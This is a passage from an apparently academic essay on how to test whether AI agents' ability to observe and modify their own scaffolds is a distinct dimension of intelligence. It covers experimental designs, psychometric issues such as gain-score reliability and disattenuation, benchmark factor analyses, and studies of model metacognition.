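Ren and colleagues write an agent as a pair, $\mathcal{A} = (\theta, \Sigma)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\Sigma$ for the scaffold. In their experiments only the scaffold changes from one round to the next:

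$$\mathcal{A}_t = (\theta, \Sigma_t).$$

If the agent is the language model and its scaffold together, it modifies itself. If the agent is only the language model, it improves its equipment. Some of the improvement can also carry over to a model that had no part in making it. Ren and colleagues took the scaffold that ELITE had developed with DeepSeek and gave it to Qwen-3.7-Plus. Without further changes, the scaffold did better on all three benchmarks than those that the two rival systems had developed with DeepSeek.

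It is too early to say whether more capable models are better at changing their own processing. With the same starting scaffold, DeepSeek solved 60.0% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks and Qwen solved 33.3%. DeepSeek also gained more from ELITE on that benchmark, 25.6 percentage points against 12.3. On Polyglot, Qwen gained more, 11.3 points against 5.3. Two models are too few to show a pattern, especially since an agent that already does well has less room to improve.

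## How to test for a separate dimension

To show that self-access is a separate dimension, researchers would need to find agents that are equally capable in general but consistently differ in how well they observe and change themselves. Agents that did well on one test of self-access would also have to do well on very different ones, and general ability would have to be a poor predictor of their scores. If tests of self-access correlated with tests of reasoning and memory about as strongly as those correlate with each other, self-access would look like another part of general intelligence. If agents were about as good at improving themselves as at improving other agents, self-access would look like an ordinary skill.

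### What changed, and what caused the change

Before comparing scores, researchers have to establish what an agent changed and whether its knowledge of itself helped cause the change. Koch proposes a test for each question but has not run either.

Koch suggests giving the agent new tasks to find out what changed. If it has changed only a local rule, it will behave differently but keep learning in much the same way, whereas if it has changed its learning procedure, it should learn differently on several new tasks too. Suppose the adjustable route-finder needs 20 searches to settle on a good search depth in its first city. If it still needs 20 in its tenth city, it has only been changing the setting. If it needs 5, it has probably changed how it finds the setting, and that kind of change belongs to the structural regime. A lucky starting value could also reduce the number of searches, so researchers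 should start the route-finder from an equally bad depth in every city.

Koch's other test measures three things separately: what the agent represents about its own workings, what it can change, and whether the representation helps cause the change. Researchers could ask the route-finder for its current search depth and check the answer, then tell it to set the depth to 4 and see whether it can. To test the causal link, they could make its clock record a forty-second search as ten seconds. If the program leaves its depth at 6 when it would otherwise have lowered it, the change depends on what the program represents about its last search. If it lowers the depth anyway, something else, such as a heat sensor, is causing the change.

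Koch also warns against using different kinds of evidence for people and machines, such as a person's account of their strategy and information an experimenter extracts from a model's activations.

### Two models with the same base score

In this invented example, two language models, A and B, run in the same scaffold, and each solves 60% of a set of tasks when it can't edit the scaffold. Researchers then let both models edit the scaffold before testing them on new tasks of the same difficulty. Model A now solves 64% and model B solves 82%.

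Both models scored 60% without write access. With it, one gained 4 percentage points and the other 22. Both had the same permission, so the permission alone can't explain the difference in gains, which is a first estimate of how well each model uses it. But editing also gives a model extra computing time, so both models should get the same extra time when tested without write access.

Two further conditions would help to locate model A's weakness.

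| Condition (invented figures) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| No write access | 60% | 60% |
| Write access | 64% | 82% |
| Write access, with instructions for a good change | 81% | 83% |
| No write access, but engineers install model B's changes | 81% | 82% |

In these results, model A can edit its scaffold competently when told what to change, so its weakness is in working out what to change. Model B's changes are just as useful when engineers install them (last row), so its advantage is in devising them.

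That could still be ordinary engineering skill. To check, researchers could ask both models to improve an unfamiliar agent that also solves 60% of the tasks. If model A raises its score to 64% and model B to 82%, the result matches the third view's prediction. If both raise it to 75%, model B is better only at improving itself, which would be much stronger evidence for a separate dimension.

The number of tasks matters too. If each percentage came from a fresh set of 100 tasks, the 18-point difference between the gains would have a standard error of about 9 points, so the difference could be largely due to chance. With 1,000 tasks in each set, the standard error would be about 3 points.

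### Whether the gain follows from ability

Two models are too few to show how gains relate to ability in general, even if the result is precise. Models A and B might have reached 60%, one through strong mathematics and the other through strong programming, and the model stronger in programming would naturally be better at editing a scaffold. With many models, researchers can check whether a broad set of ability tests predicts the gain. If the tests predict nearly all of the variation, the gain is probably another measure of general ability.

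Simply correlating each model's gain with its base score would be a mistake, because the gain is the new score minus the base score. A model that was unlucky in the base test will seem to start low and gain a lot. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* describes the same problem in trials of blood-pressure drugs. Many trials seemed to show that the drugs worked better in patients with very high blood pressure, but the pattern disappeared under more appropriate analysis. The distortion can be large even without measurement error. If the scores before and after are unrelated and have the same variance, the expected correlation between the starting score and the gain is −.71, according to *Most evidence for the compensation account of cognitive training is unreliable*.

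The maximum score also makes gains harder to compare, because a model that starts at 90% can gain at most 10 points. Education researchers often divide the gain by the room for improvement, which would give model A 4/40, or 10%, and model B 22/40, or 55%. But *Normal gains* argues that measurement error can make even these adjusted gains correlate with the starting score.

Gains are also less reliable than the scores they come from. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences, and researchers often estimate it by testing the same subjects twice. *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research* gives a formula for the reliability of a difference between two scores with reliabilities $r_1$ and $r_2$ and a correlation of $r_{12}$:

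$$r_D = \frac{r_1 + r_2 - 2r_{12}}{2 - 2r_{12}}.$$

If both scores have a reliability of 0.9 and they correlate at 0.8, the reliability of the gain is only $0.2/0.4 = 0.5$. Much of the real difference between models cancels out in the subtraction, while the errors in both scores remain.

A better approach is to measure general ability with separate tests, use the results to predict how each model will score with write access to its own processes, and compare the prediction with its actual score. If the models that score higher than predicted do so again on a second set of tasks, and also do well on other tests of self-access, then they have a real ability that general ability doesn't account for.

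### When a noisy test looks like a second dimension

Measurement error lowers the correlation between two tests, so one ability can look like two if one of the tests is noisy. The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a correction in 1904. If two tests have an observed correlation of $r_{xy}$ and reliabilities of $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$, the correlation between the underlying abilities is approximately

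$$\frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}}.$$

Suppose a test of general ability has a reliability of 0.9, a test of self-access has a reliability of 0.5, and their observed correlation is 0.6. Correcting for the tests' unreliability gives a correlation of $0.6/\sqrt{0.45}$, or about 0.89. This raises the estimate of how much variation the two abilities share from 36% to 80%.

The result depends on which kind of reliability researchers use to correct the correlation. The measures of metacognition that Rahnev examined were unstable over time but very consistent between two halves of the same session. If the self-access test had a reliability of 0.9 between halves and 0.5 between days, the corrected correlation would be 0.67 using the first figure and 0.89 using the second. Psychologists have no fixed cutoff, but many treat a value below about 0.7 as a sign of two distinct abilities. By that standard,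 0.67 would suggest two abilities and 0.89 would not.

The correction is also unstable. In *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023) simulated experiments on tasks that require people to ignore distractions. The true correlation between tasks was 0.80, but the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, and about 10% were above 1, the highest possible correlation. They note that giving each participant more trials reduces the bias in the observed correlation, while adding participants only makes researchers more confident in a biased figure.

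If researchers test 50 models, the usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.63 to 1 for the example's corrected correlation of 0.89, which is too wide to tell one dimension from two. With 1,000 models the interval would be about 0.84 to 0.95, but far fewer than 1,000 models have been developed independently. Even these intervals are too narrow. As Moss (2026) points out in *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations*, the usual formula treats the reliabilities as known, but researchers have to estimate them too. In one of Moss's examples, with reliabilities of 0.5 and an observed correlation of 0.6, accounting for the uncertainty in the reliabilities moves the lower end of the interval from 0.95 to 0.84.

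This correction can't solve other problems. *The reliability paradox* explains that a task can produce a dependable effect in nearly everyone and still be poor at ranking people. The aquarium test may have this weakness, since every model passed its basic version. Some measures of self-monitoring also depend on how well a person does the task, even though researchers designed them not to. *Measuring metacognitive performance* reports that one popular measure falls as task performance rises. Such a measure could correlate negatively with ability for reasons unrelated to self-access.

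### Factor analyses of AI benchmarks

Researchers already use factor analysis to find how many dimensions underlie AI systems' results. They treat the models as test-takers and the tasks as test questions, as *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) explains.

Early results differed. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a 2023 analysis that found three factors in 29 models: language modeling, reasoning and comprehension. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a general factor that contributed to every test, plus a narrower one for reading, writing and specialist knowledge.

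More recent analyses of standard benchmarks mostly find one dominant factor. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) finds a single factor of general ability in public rankings. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90% for five benchmarks. But these benchmarks mainly test knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, so they can't show whether self-access is a separate dimension.

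*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 open models from 23 families on 13 tasks adapted from psychology, including two on metacognition. In one, models answered general questions and rated their confidence. In the other, they decided whether strings of letters followed a hidden grammar and bet one or two sweets on each answer.

The researchers found two dimensions. The first accounted for 39% of the variation and had a correlation of about 0.8 with model size. The second was unstable and did not correspond to metacognition. They also tested whether sorting the tasks into five groups, one of them metacognition, helped predict the scores of a model family they had left out. The groups reduced the prediction error by about 3%, but the margin of error around that estimate included zero, and about 15% of random groupings did at least as well.

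This is weak evidence against a separate dimension, because the betting test measured very little. Its reliability was only 0.515, and 37 of the 54 models always made the same bet. One version of Gemma was right 87% of the time, yet always bet the smaller amount. When Hou and colleagues changed the labels on the bets, many models kept choosing the same letter, whatever amount it stood for. The confidence ratings were therefore the only useful test of metacognition, and one test can't show that a group of abilities belongs together.

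The confidence ratings gave different results depending on how the researchers obtained them. The researchers measured how often a right answer gets a higher rating than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. For 41 models, they could also use the probabilities that the model assigned to the possible answers. These probabilities scored 0.76, while the models' stated confidence scored 0.57. An outsider could therefore read much better information from the models than the models reported, so a benchmark that used the probabilities would measure what its designer can read from a model rather than what the model can report.

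A model's stated confidence may not be about the model itself either. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. When one model was confident and another wasn't, the confident one was only slightly more likely to do better, and that advantage disappeared once the researchers adjusted for overall performance. Mathematics seemed to be an exception, but some models worked out the answer before saying whether they could.

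Moran and Whiting also found that confidence and performance each had a single main dimension, and that the two were largely unrelated on questions that divided the models. The models shared an estimate of which questions are hard for language models in general. That is ordinary knowledge about the world, so the finding is not evidence that self-knowledge is separate from ability.

Useful tests would need questions that a model can't answer from general knowledge, such as whether researchers have altered its activations or how much weight it gives each feature when it makes a choice. They would also need to measure whether a model can change its own processes, which none of these analyses did. Several models from one family are not independent evidence, so researchers would have to check, as Hou and colleagues did, whether their results hold for model families they left out of the analysis.

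### How existing frameworks score it

Researchers who measure progress toward general AI have to decide where metacognition belongs without this evidence. The list of abilities from Hendrycks and colleagues has no component for it. The two nearest tests, inferring a sorting rule and avoiding made-up facts, are worth 1% and 4% of the total score, so a system that failed both but passed everything else would score 95%. In 2025, GPT-5 scored zero on both and 57% overall.

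A system weak only in metacognition would stand out more in the profiles that Burnell and colleagues propose, though they acknowledge that few good tests of metacognition exist. The two frameworks differ less than they seem to, because Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing a system's full profile as well as its total. Neither framework shows that its categories match how abilities group together in AI systems, and the results from Hou and colleagues give some reason to doubt that categories from human psychology will.

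Hendrycks and colleagues give some credit for shallow self-modification. Long-term memory storage is worth 10%, and they suggest that a system might achieve it with a module that continually adjusts the model's weights. But they put deeper self-improvement outside their definition of AGI. They use the term "Recursive AI" for a system that can do all of AI research and produce much more advanced systems without human help, and say it could arrive before or after AGI.

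Comparing AI systems with people, as Burnell and colleagues do, would not work for deep write access. People can't rewrite their own learning mechanisms, so any system with even a little of this ability would outperform the whole human sample. Burnell and colleagues expect they will need to expand their list to include abilities that people lack, and give sensing with laser pulses as an existing example.

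### Models and whole systems

Burnell and colleagues chose to score whole systems because companies often don't disclose how their systems work and the parts may be hard to separate. A test of the model alone would also be a poor guide to how the system performs in use. They acknowledge that this choice makes a model's apparent intelligence depend on its scaffold, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. A history quiz no longer tests a system's memory if the system can search the internet.

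In the invented example, this choice would hide that the two models have equal ability but different skill in changing themselves. If editing the scaffold were a built-in feature, the whole-system scores would be 64% and 82%, and model B would look more intelligent. If neither system had the feature, both would score 60% and look the same. Researchers can find the difference only by testing both models with and without the feature.

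Hendrycks and colleagues are more suspicious of such aids. They call workarounds that hide a weakness "capability contortions", such as using internet search to make up for unreliable recall. By that standard, a scaffold that a model rewrote to get around its own limits might also be a contortion, even if devising it took considerable skill.

In *Just aware enough*, Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) discuss a similar problem with robot swarms, where testing one drone reveals little about what the swarm can do. They argue that an evaluation method should work at any scale and not assume which scale is right. A study of self-access could likewise report results for the model alone, the model in a fixed scaffold, and the model in a scaffold it can edit. Koch adds that researchers must say which of these they mean by "the agent" and use that meaning throughout.
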